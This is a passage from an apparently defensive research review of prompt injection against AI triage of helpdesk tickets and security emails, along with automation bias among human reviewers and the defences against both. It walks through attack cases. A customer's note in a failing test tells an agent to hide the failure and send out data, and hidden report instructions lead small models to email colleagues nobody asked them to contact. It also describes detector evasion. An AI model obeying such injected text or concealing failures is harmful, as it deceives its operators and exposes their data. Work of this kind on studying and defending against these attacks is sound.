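|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 46% | 52% |

The false "harmless" verdict raised the share of analysts who missed a malicious email from 17% to 46%. The false "malicious" verdict made no clear difference, although analysts without AI also got nearly half of those emails wrong. Analysts who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, so they seem to have investigated after a "malicious" verdict and moved on after a "harmless" one, which helps an intruder who wants an alert dismissed.

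The real figure could be worse than 46%. The agent had classified all of these emails correctly before Bono changed its verdicts, so they were not especially deceptive. An email that does fool a model may also be harder for a person to recognise.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with helpdesk staff. The closest may be *AI Knows Best?* (2025), in which tutors and paid online workers made decisions about teaching. When they saw a wrong AI label, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and online workers 75.5% of the time. People without AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

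### Why reviewers miss the error

A human helpdesk reviewer usually sees the model's label before reading the ticket. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this order with 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some saw the AI's diagnosis first, and others had to commit to their own before seeing it. When the AI also wrote an explanation, showing its advice first raised by 19 percentage points the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right.

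The order did not change the physicians' final accuracy overall. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no significant difference between the two orders among 70 clinicians, who scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% without it. The AI alone did about as well as the clinicians who used it, so deferring to it usually helped, but an attacker changes this by choosing the cases in which the AI is wrong.

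A fluent explanation can make a wrong label more convincing. Xu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points when it came with only a confidence score, and by 21.1 points when a language model explained it. Wrong advice barely affected the physicians. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says experts can test an explanation against what they know, while for other people it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". But the physicians had a very hard task. They put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time before seeing the AI's answer, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy.

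If the reviewer reads a summary instead of the ticket, even an expert may have nothing to check it against. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or contained errors. Those omissions were accidental, but Pandey and Bhujang caused similar ones deliberately by putting text in logs as an intruder would. Showing more of the model's work may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), people given a long list of an agent's steps with summaries in between still missed small errors that had large effects.

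Time pressure is a plausible reason that reviewers accept wrong AI advice, but the evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with AI advice and sometimes under time pressure. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. A busy helpdesk agent can also leave a ticket unopened, an option this experiment did not allow.

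Reviewers may also accept a wrong label because correcting it takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Requiring participants to correct each figure they rejected made them accept more errors, but also reject fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth did not help. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. A wrong impact score is probably closer to the second kind of error.

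People also stop looking for errors they rarely find. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Right after the agent had visibly failed at another task, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small. Participants were also often very confident after missing a defect, and learning the results of the previous round did not correct this.

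Accepting the machine's answer isn't always careless, however. Bono told the analysts that the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right about 95% of the time. Suppose an analyst examines an email that the agent has cleared and thinks it is malicious. Analysts without AI flagged 83% of the malicious emails that Bono had mislabelled, but also 35% of ordinary harmless ones. If the analyst's mistakes are independent of the agent's, the probability that the email really is malicious is

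(0.05 × 0.83) / (0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.35) = 0.11

Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one. Flagging this email would therefore earn 4 × 0.11 = 0.44 points on average, while accepting the agent's verdict would earn 0.89, so the analyst would score higher by ignoring the suspicion. But the 95% is an average over ordinary email. If an attacker knows how to get messages past the agent, the agent's verdict on those messages is much less reliable, and the analyst can't tell which ones they are.

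### Reviewers who resist

Some experiments find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake or expertise in, while the other four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. But expertise does not reliably prevent the bias, since it also appeared among Qazi and colleagues' physicians and Bono's analysts, who were experts doing familiar work. Nobody in those experiments, however, was responsible for a real patient or network.

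Very experienced readers were less influenced by wrong AI advice than inexperienced ones in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. On the scans with false markings, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers gave that rating 63.3% of the time in both conditions. A helpdesk that has its newest staff check the model's labels should expect results closer to those of the inexperienced readers.

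Attitudes and training may also matter. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), respondents from the US Military Academy had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy tasks, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice results.

People resist AI advice most when they have already made up their own minds. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed 10 experimental datasets on subjects including medical diagnosis, fake videos and false news. When people had judged a case correctly and the AI then disagreed, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. They adopted the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time when their own was wrong.

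There is less evidence from ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a clinical trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Notes by doctors who received the chatbot's report did not differ systematically from notes by doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the report, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

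### Low-priority errors stay hidden

Even excellent reviewers can't correct the priority of tickets they don't open. Suppose senders trick the triage system into setting the priority too high on 100 tickets and too low on another 100. If staff open every high-priority ticket but only 10% of the low-priority ones, and notice 60% of the errors in the tickets they open, they will notice about 60 of the wrongly raised priorities and 6 of the wrongly lowered ones.

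corrected errors = wrong tickets × share opened × share noticed

| | Wrongly raised | Wrongly lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tickets | 100 | 100 |
| Opened by staff | 100 | 10 |
| Corrected | 60 | 6 |
| Still wrong | 40 | 94 |

Better reviewers would barely change the right-hand column. If staff noticed 90% of the errors in the tickets they opened, they would correct 90 of the raised tickets but only 9 of the lowered ones. Opening twice as many low-priority tickets would help more, because it would increase the number of lowered tickets corrected from 6 to 12. Some of those corrections would come too late, since staff leave low-priority tickets until last.

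The corrections would also mislead a helpdesk manager who saw nothing else. Of the 66 errors that staff corrected, 60 (91%) were tickets with too high a priority, so the manager would conclude that the model sets priorities too high and might tell it to be stricter. That would push more of the urgent tickets into the part of the queue that staff rarely open.

The manager can avoid this mistake if staff choose at random which 10% of tickets to open. If they notice 60% of the errors in those tickets and make 6 corrections, the true number of wrongly lowered tickets is 6 / (0.10 × 0.60) = 100. With so few corrections, a real estimate would be rough, and it requires knowing what share of errors staff overlook. The estimate would be far too low if staff chose tickets by their summaries, because they would skip those with reassuring summaries.

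Bono's results suggest that the number of verdicts analysts open matters more than how often they notice errors in them. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts caught 46% of the false "malicious" ones and 54% of the false "harmless" ones. But Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent considers harmless, so in practice analysts would catch none of the false "harmless" verdicts. Bono recommends this arrangement, arguing that analysts mostly agree with such verdicts anyway.

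If 120 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, the agent in Bono's pessimistic scenario finds 80% of the malicious emails, and 80% of the emails it flags are malicious. It then closes 880 emails, including 24 malicious ones. Analysts who read all 880 would find about 13 of the 24 but wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails. Reading them all may well be too much work if the agent's mistakes are accidental. It is more worthwhile if attackers can cause the mistakes, because then the number of malicious emails among the 880 depends on how hard they try.

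### Approval without an independent judgement

An approval step, like the supervised modes in some products, guarantees that a person sees each proposed change. In the queue calculation, it could raise the share opened to 100%. But the person may approve the change without judging the ticket independently. The probability that an error gets through is

P(model is wrong) × P(reviewer misses the error, given that the model is wrong)

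Suppose an attacker gets the model to clear 10% of malicious messages. If reviewers judged the messages without seeing the verdict and missed 17%, as Bono's control group did, 0.10 × 0.17 = 1.7% of the malicious messages would get through. That share would rise to 4.6% if they saw the verdict and missed 46%. The approval step still helps, but it lets through 2.7 times as many malicious messages as an independent check would.

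Adding another opinion doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Some reviewers may ask a chatbot, as scientists do with papers, which then reads the same manipulated text. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that had first answered a question correctly gave up their answer for wrong AI advice 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when several AIs agreed on the wrong answer. Two people who have both seen the model's label aren't independent either, and Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between them can make their work look better than it is.

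In the experiments with planted advice, the advice was wrong but the case was real, so a careful person could find the error by studying the case. With a false explanation like the payroll story, the reviewer gets the same false information as the model and has to check it against another source. An instruction in white text is easier to catch in this respect, because the reviewer sees an ordinary complaint with a strangely high priority.

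Some interface changes have made reviewers more independent of the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared ways of helping people check facts. Showing them the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, improved their accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. No other method it compared did both. A helpdesk could show reviewers the number of affected users and the stated deadline, and reveal the AI's suggested priority only after they have chosen one.

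Qazi and colleagues tested a warning signal in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But the case descriptions were accurate, so the three models had a fair chance of spotting a bad recommendation. If a support ticket contained false information, all three models would read it.

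Other changes mainly make people more confident in their decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

Berger and colleagues propose a stricter separation. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all 10 datasets, this would have been more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which a person accepts or rejects AI advice. The average gain was 4.45 percentage points. But the AI in those datasets was right 77% of the time, and when it was wrong, the separate judgements did 11.9 points worse than the usual arrangement because the second person often sided with the AI.

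An attacker makes such cases more common. Suppose each person judges a ticket correctly with probability *h*, and the sender has caused the model to assign the wrong priority. The result is then correct only if both people are right, which happens with probability *h*². With *h* = 0.7, that is 49%, compared with 70% for one person working without AI. A helpdesk could avoid this loss for wrongly lowered tickets by using the higher priority whenever the person's and the model's differ. The first person's correct judgement would then be enough, although more tickets would end up at the top of the queue.

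Both versions require someone to read the ticket before seeing the label, which loses much of the time AI triage saves. A helpdesk could still do this for a random sample of low-priority tickets, and perhaps for every ticket that mentions a stolen account.

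## Defences in helpdesk and workflow systems

Since people miss some of a triage model's mistakes, an operator also needs to limit what the model can do when an injection succeeds. *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) tests such limits on an agent that reads failed software tests and writes a summary for a team's chat channel. One of the failures contained a hostile note from a customer. In 55 runs between 8 and 29 November 2026, one open model acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages and two others did so in 12 and 9, but the software around the models stopped every attempt.

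### How a delivery note reached the agent

The test system has a small web page that lists orders, and customers can attach a delivery note to an order. The page should cut long notes to 40 characters. Cypress, a testing tool, checks this and, if the check fails, prints an error message with the text it expected and the text it found. The message is 620 characters long, and 407 of those are the customer's note. The agent receives the whole message in its prompt.

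The note begins like an ordinary delivery instruction, but the rest is addressed to the AI. It contains a false explanation that this test is known to fail at random. It also contains instructions to leave the failure out of the summary, send the details to an outside address, use a screenshot tool and a shell, and open the summary with an alert to the whole channel and a link that carries data from the run. Leaving out the failure could do the most damage, because the team might then release broken software. Cutting off the agent's internet access would not prevent that omission.

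Mikhalev gave the agent no credentials for Cypress, for the chat service Slack, or for Kubernetes, which runs its software. The agent can only read the test run through one program and post one message through another, called the notifier. A triage starts only when a signed event for a failed run arrives, so a stranger can't trigger the agent with a fake one. The title of the notifier's design record indicates that the notifier writes the facts, which suggests that ordinary code lists the failed tests. If so, the model can't hide a failure by leaving it out.

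The two models that seldom obeyed the note still copied its text into nearly every summary they wrote, so the team would read a stranger's words in a message from its own tool. If another model later read those summaries, for example to write a weekly report, it would read the note too. None of the restrictions forbids this, because an agent that reports errors has to be able to quote them.

This is one practitioner's test system, and Mikhalev says it is not a product and nobody runs it in production. All 495 triages involved the same note. The restrictions held against that note, but an attacker who could study them and try again might find a gap.

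### Marking the ticket as untrusted

Mikhalev chose not to filter the error messages, reasoning that no filter can tell instructions from data in free text. Many operators start with a simpler defence, marking the sender's text with tags and a warning. In Pandey and Bhujang's security logs, marking stopped most forged notes from changing a label but was much less effective at protecting summaries.

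It does very little against false claims. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested seven defences on 90 cases in which an outsider tries to change the result of a task the agent is already doing. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The shop's order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer wants $1,074.99. The buyer's evidence may include a demand for that amount, an invented policy that adds $175 for repairs, or a false warning that a smaller refund will lead to a chargeback.

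Zhang and colleagues count all of these as prompt injection, even those without a command, because they define an attack as text that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. Under this definition, the employee's false payroll story is prompt injection if the helpdesk determines impact from its own records, but not if it asks senders how many people a fault affects.

The table gives averages for five models, among them GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

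| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Marking outside text | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Removing suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Removing them and checking actions against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Limiting tools and their inputs by policy | 15.4% | 74.9% |
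| Checking the evidence for each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Taking important values only from trusted fields | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Even the undefended models had some help, because each request identified which record or procedure was authoritative. Triage prompts often don't. The attackers also wrote their texts in advance. Attackers who adapt to a defence do much better, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies in which they beat every published defence they tried, eight in one study and twelve in the other.

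Operators sometimes shorten the sender's text as well. Canale gave the triage model at most 400 characters of the content attached to each log event. That limit would have cut only the last seven characters from the note in Mikhalev's experiment.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate, usually small model that reads incoming text before the triage model does and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. It's easy to add because the triage model and its prompt stay the same. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on records that agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries, bank transactions and customer orders.

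The detectors flagged anywhere from none to more than 90% of harmless records. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 66.9% of records from a simulated customer service desk. A helpdesk that tests a detector only on emails may therefore see far more false alarms once it adds account records to the prompt.

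Liu then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts, and measured the share of injections it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% on one benchmark and 2.1% on another. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from the first benchmark. A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, caught 82.2% and 100% on the two agent benchmarks. Liu considers all these rates upper bounds, because an attacker who knew the detector would get past it more often.

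Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 tickets contain an injected instruction. A detector that catches 82% of them and flags 1% of the rest will flag about 16 attacks and 100 harmless tickets, so only 14% of its alarms are real.

Many of the false alarms may come from people who report security problems. Three detectors in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) scored above 0.96 out of 1 on text like their training data but flagged a substantial share of harmless messages about security. Models trained specifically to find injections wrongly flagged 38% and 47% of the difficult harmless messages, while two more general safety models flagged 15% and 18% but missed many more attacks.

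An employee who reports a fraudulent email to the helpdesk usually forwards it, including any injected text. If the software drops tickets flagged for prompt injection, the attacker's text can get the report deleted. Sending flagged tickets to a person avoids this, but that person also has to read the false alarms.

Some detectors give a second model a small test task along with the ticket, and treat a wrong answer as a sign that the ticket contains a competing command. Choudhary and colleagues evaded such detectors with text that let the second model pass its test, and detection rates fell as low as 1.5%.

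Detectors are also much better at finding commands than false claims. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, removing suspected injections cut the success rate of texts that stated the attacker's goal from 15.0% to 2.4%. For texts that misstated the current facts, the rate fell only from 18.6% to 12.1%. The payroll story is of the second kind, and nothing obvious about a sentence on payroll in a ticket about a report would trigger a detector.

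### Training models to resist

Developers can also attack the triage model automatically, keep the injections that work, and train the model to resist them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which researchers at three universities compared two attack tools. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

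The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. These numbers are small, and the researchers had picked tasks on which the original model was weak, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of their four comparisons.

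The likely reason is that an attacking tool, once it finds a trick that works, keeps rewording it, so thousands of attacks may teach the model to resist only a few tricks. The paper's system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, ordinary injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

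Checking an action against the request works well if the action is strange, like sending a payment while summarising an email. It may not help much with triage, where the operator asked the model to assign a priority. A false explanation changes only which priority the model chooses, so there is no added action for the model to question. Training a model to resist injected commands may even backfire, as with the resistance-trained Llama model that replied to emails unasked more often than the ordinary one.

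### Restricting answers and tools

Operators can plan for attacks that deceive the model by limiting their effects. Restricting the model to a fixed list of answers keeps the sender's words out of the output, but the list usually includes the answer the sender wants. Limits on tools have a similar weakness, as the same practitioner showed in an earlier experiment.

*Prompt Injection Evals* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes six small open models performing office tasks on a company network with no route to the internet. Some of the reports the models read contained hidden instructions. The email tool accepted only addresses inside the company.

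| Model | Hidden instructions acted on, of 12 | Unrequested emails to colleagues | Refused attempts to email outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-1B | 6 | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 3 | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 1 | 0 | 5 |

No email left the company, but the models sent 47 to colleagues nobody had asked them to contact. When a report included an instruction to copy in an outside auditor, Granite-4.0-1B wrote to an internal address instead, because the software running the model let it write only permitted addresses. When Mikhalev hid this restriction from the model, it tried to email outsiders 37 times, and the email tool blocked every attempt.

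Qwen3.5-2B never obeyed a hidden instruction. The email tool refused 18 of the model's attempts to send company data to outside addresses, all made at the request of its own users. A test that measured only resistance to injection would give this model a perfect score, although it depended on the tool's restriction more than any other model did.

Restrictions work best when developers can specify exactly what a program must prevent. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a program that checked each reply before delivery let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. A program can search replies for known secrets, but it cannot detect a wrong priority in the same way, because each of the five priorities is right for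 some ticket.

Zhang and colleagues found that 15.4% of attacks succeeded when they limited the agent's tools, compared with 17.0% without a defence. The limits helped little because a buyer who wants a larger refund needs only the refund tool, which the agent must use for its normal work. In a closer analysis of two models, two systems that checked the agent's actions blocked at most 9.7% of the harmful calls.

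Permissions still matter for preventing data theft. *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions*, a guide by the practitioner alokrm, gives the example of an assistant that summarises one ticket. The application, not the ticket text, determines who is asking, which ticket the assistant may open and where the summary may go. If the ticket mentions another ticket's number, the assistant still can't open that other ticket. These restrictions would have stopped Costello's attack on ServiceNow, in which a ticket led an agent to copy a restricted one.

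The software company Elastic splits its triage of security bug reports between two temporary machines. The first analyses the report and never runs untrusted code. The second runs the code to reproduce the fault, but has no access to the full collection of reports. An attacker whose report takes over the second machine therefore can't read what other researchers have submitted. A malicious report might still cause the model on the first machine to rate a harmless bug as serious.

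### Taking impact from records

Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source authorized to set it. At a helpdesk, this would mean taking impact from the company's records and letting the ticket influence only urgency.

Suppose the records list the employee as the only user of the report that will not open. If a model believes her story that the whole company's payroll depends on it and runs tonight, her ticket gets priority 1 instead of 5. With the impact fixed at 3, the same story gives

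priority = 3 + 1 − 1 = 3

She has still gained two places on the scale by lying about urgency. But no story can take her any higher, since urgency can't go below 1. If *r* is the impact in the records, the priority always lies between *r* and *r* + 2:

| Impact in the records | Highest priority the text can obtain | Lowest priority the text can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (enterprise) | 1 | 3 |
| 2 (department) | 2 | 4 |
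| 3 (single user) | 3 | 5 |

The rule also limits how far a ticket's text can lower its priority. If a fault affects the whole company, reassuring text can lower the priority to 3 but not to 5.

The software has to find the affected system's record without relying on the ticket's description. If the triage model picks the system from the description, as ServiceNow's components can, the employee can name the payroll system instead of the report. The fixed rule then looks up the payroll system's impact and gives her ticket a 1. A safer design has her open the form from the report's error page, or checks her account to see what she tried to open.

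#### When the records are wrong

Now suppose her story is true. The finance team started using the report for payroll last month, and nobody updated the records. The ticket should have priority 1, but the rule gives it 3, so it waits behind every ticket with priority 1 or 2 while the payroll run fails. She can't correct this by writing more in the ticket, because the rule is designed to ignore what she writes about impact. Any error in the recorded impact shifts the priority by the same amount.

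Records can also overstate how important something is. If payroll stopped using the report a year ago but the records still list it as essential, anyone can get priority 1 for a trivial fault in it by claiming top urgency.

The rule's value depends on how many senders lie and how many records are wrong. In a batch of 1,000 tickets, for example, 20 might report company-wide faults and 980 might report faults that affect one person each. If 5% of the 980 senders falsely claim a company-wide fault, a model that accepts every claim raises 49 false alarms. If the records wrongly give 10% of the company-wide faults an impact of 3 and are otherwise right, the fixed rule prevents all 49 false alarms but hides 2 real emergencies.

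harm ratio at which the rule breaks even = false alarms prevented / emergencies hidden = 49 / 2 = 24.5

The rule is better than no rule as long as a hidden emergency does less than 24.5 times the harm of a false alarm. If only 1% of senders lie, the rule prevents about 10 false alarms and that threshold falls to about 5. A missed payroll run could easily do more than five times the harm of a false alarm, so a company with honest staff and careless record-keeping might do better without the rule.

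A compromise is to apply the recorded impact but have a person check every ticket that claims a larger one. In the example, this means 51 checks per 1,000 tickets, 49 for false claims and 2 for real emergencies whose recorded impact is too low. The person can phone the finance team, which the triage model cannot do. The two emergencies then wait only until somebody makes the call, provided the checks have their own short deadline instead of waiting in the priority 3 queue. Tickets about new systems also need a check by a person, because those systems may have no recorded impact.

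There seems to be no published test of such a rule on helpdesk priorities. The closest evidence is the last row of the table from Zhang and colleagues, which covers CaMeL, a system that records where each value came from and accepts amounts and recipients only from trusted fields. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time, but the agents completed only 13.3% of their ordinary tasks, and an agent that finishes so little has fewer chances to do harm. Those agents had to write messages and combine many values, whereas a helpdesk would apply the rule to a single field and would probably lose much less ordinary work.

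### Approval for the remaining actions

Operators usually have a person approve actions that can't be checked against a record. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro. The agent only read data in 96.9% of its tool calls. Requiring a person to approve the rest would mean about 31 approvals per 1,000 calls, few enough to review each one properly.

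In an incident Somarouthu recounts, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent put a diagnosis on the ticket less than 14 minutes later, and the engineer on call chose the next step by typing one sentence. This saves a tired person a lot of work, but the decision then rests on the agent's account of what it read, which people often accept even when it is wrong. Monitoring software opened this ticket, so no sender could use it to try to persuade the agent. A ticket written by a customer would be less reliable.

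Approval can also fail with a careful reviewer, if the assistant shows one change and then makes another. alokrm recommends tying each approval to the exact operation, including its target and destination, and keeping the record of approvals where the model can't write to it. For a priority change, ordinary code would then fill the approval screen with the ticket number, the old and new values, and the recorded impact.

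A helpdesk can also decide in advance to believe certain claims. The triage chatbot in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) ends the automated chat when a customer shows signs of vulnerability and directs them to a more suitable channel, such as a phone line to a specialist team. Some customers may fake vulnerability to reach a person, which takes up some of the specialists' time, but this is probably better than leaving a desperate customer with a chatbot.

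### Auditing low-priority tickets

Most of the defences described so far can let a ticket drop to the bottom of the queue without anyone noticing, so staff have to read some of the tickets there. They should pick these at random and judge each one from its original text before seeing the model's label. The sample should include tickets that the software closed automatically.

The sample has to be larger than a manager might expect. If a share *s* of low-priority tickets has a wrongly lowered priority and staff notice a share *d* of the errors they look at, the chance that a sample of *n* tickets turns up nothing is about

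(1 − *s* × *d*)ⁿ

Suppose 50 of 10,000 low-priority tickets are misclassified (*s* = 0.005) and staff notice 60% of the errors they review (*d* = 0.6). If they review a sample of 200 tickets, they have a 55% chance of finding no errors. They must review about 1,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. The sample needed for 5% is roughly 3 / (*s* × *d*).

Even then, the audit corrects few tickets. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 5 of the 50 errors, and staff would notice 3. An attacker who needs only one ticket to disappear has a 94% chance of escaping the audit. The audit is mainly useful for detecting that something is wrong with the model, so that the helpdesk can search for similar tickets or change the rules.

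Staff have a better chance of catching an injection if they use account records to identify the riskiest tickets and read all of them. Tickets from accounts with a recent password reset or a login from a new country are good candidates. Choosing tickets by their wording would be a mistake, because a sender who wants to avoid attention will leave out alarming words.

A helpdesk can also test the model on old tickets whose outcomes staff already know. Staff should count emergencies ranked too low separately from trivial faults ranked too high, because the first kind of error is far more serious.

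Old tickets may contain few deliberate attacks, so a helpdesk can plant its own, using false explanations and forged notes as well as commands, and count how many of those tickets get the wrong priority. Mikhalev repeats the office tests every day. The number of instructions the models obey varies from day to day, but no emails have left the company.

### What vendors promise and what researchers have tested

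Helpdesk vendors already supply parts of these defences, but their customers have to choose the right settings. ServiceNow calculates priority with a fixed rule, though the impact value used in that rule may come from an untrustworthy record. It also offers a supervised mode for agents' tools. Atlassian advises customers to limit the AI's access and require approval for its changes. Zendesk lets staff correct a label afterwards, which helps only if somebody opens the ticket.

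GitHub built one limit into its platform in June 2026, when it changed the shared cache after the attack on Cline. An agent can still edit issues if the project's owner has given it permission, so a misleading issue could still get the wrong label.

Most public tests of these products have been demonstrations of attacks. Costello's ticket attack succeeded with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on, which shows that the protection can fail but not how often it does. Cato Networks attacked an assistant with a support engineer's full access rather than the narrow access that Atlassian recommends. Supabase did test its own warnings and found that they reduced the risk without eliminating it.

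Operators also test their own systems. *Helping Customers in Distress* describes testing input filters with thousands of attack prompts and harmless examples, and having people attack the chatbot with fake chat history, code and messages in other languages. A customer can calmly invent a deadline without using any of these methods, so a helpdesk that buys a triage product should ask for test results on believable lies, measured by how many tickets ended up with the wrong priority.
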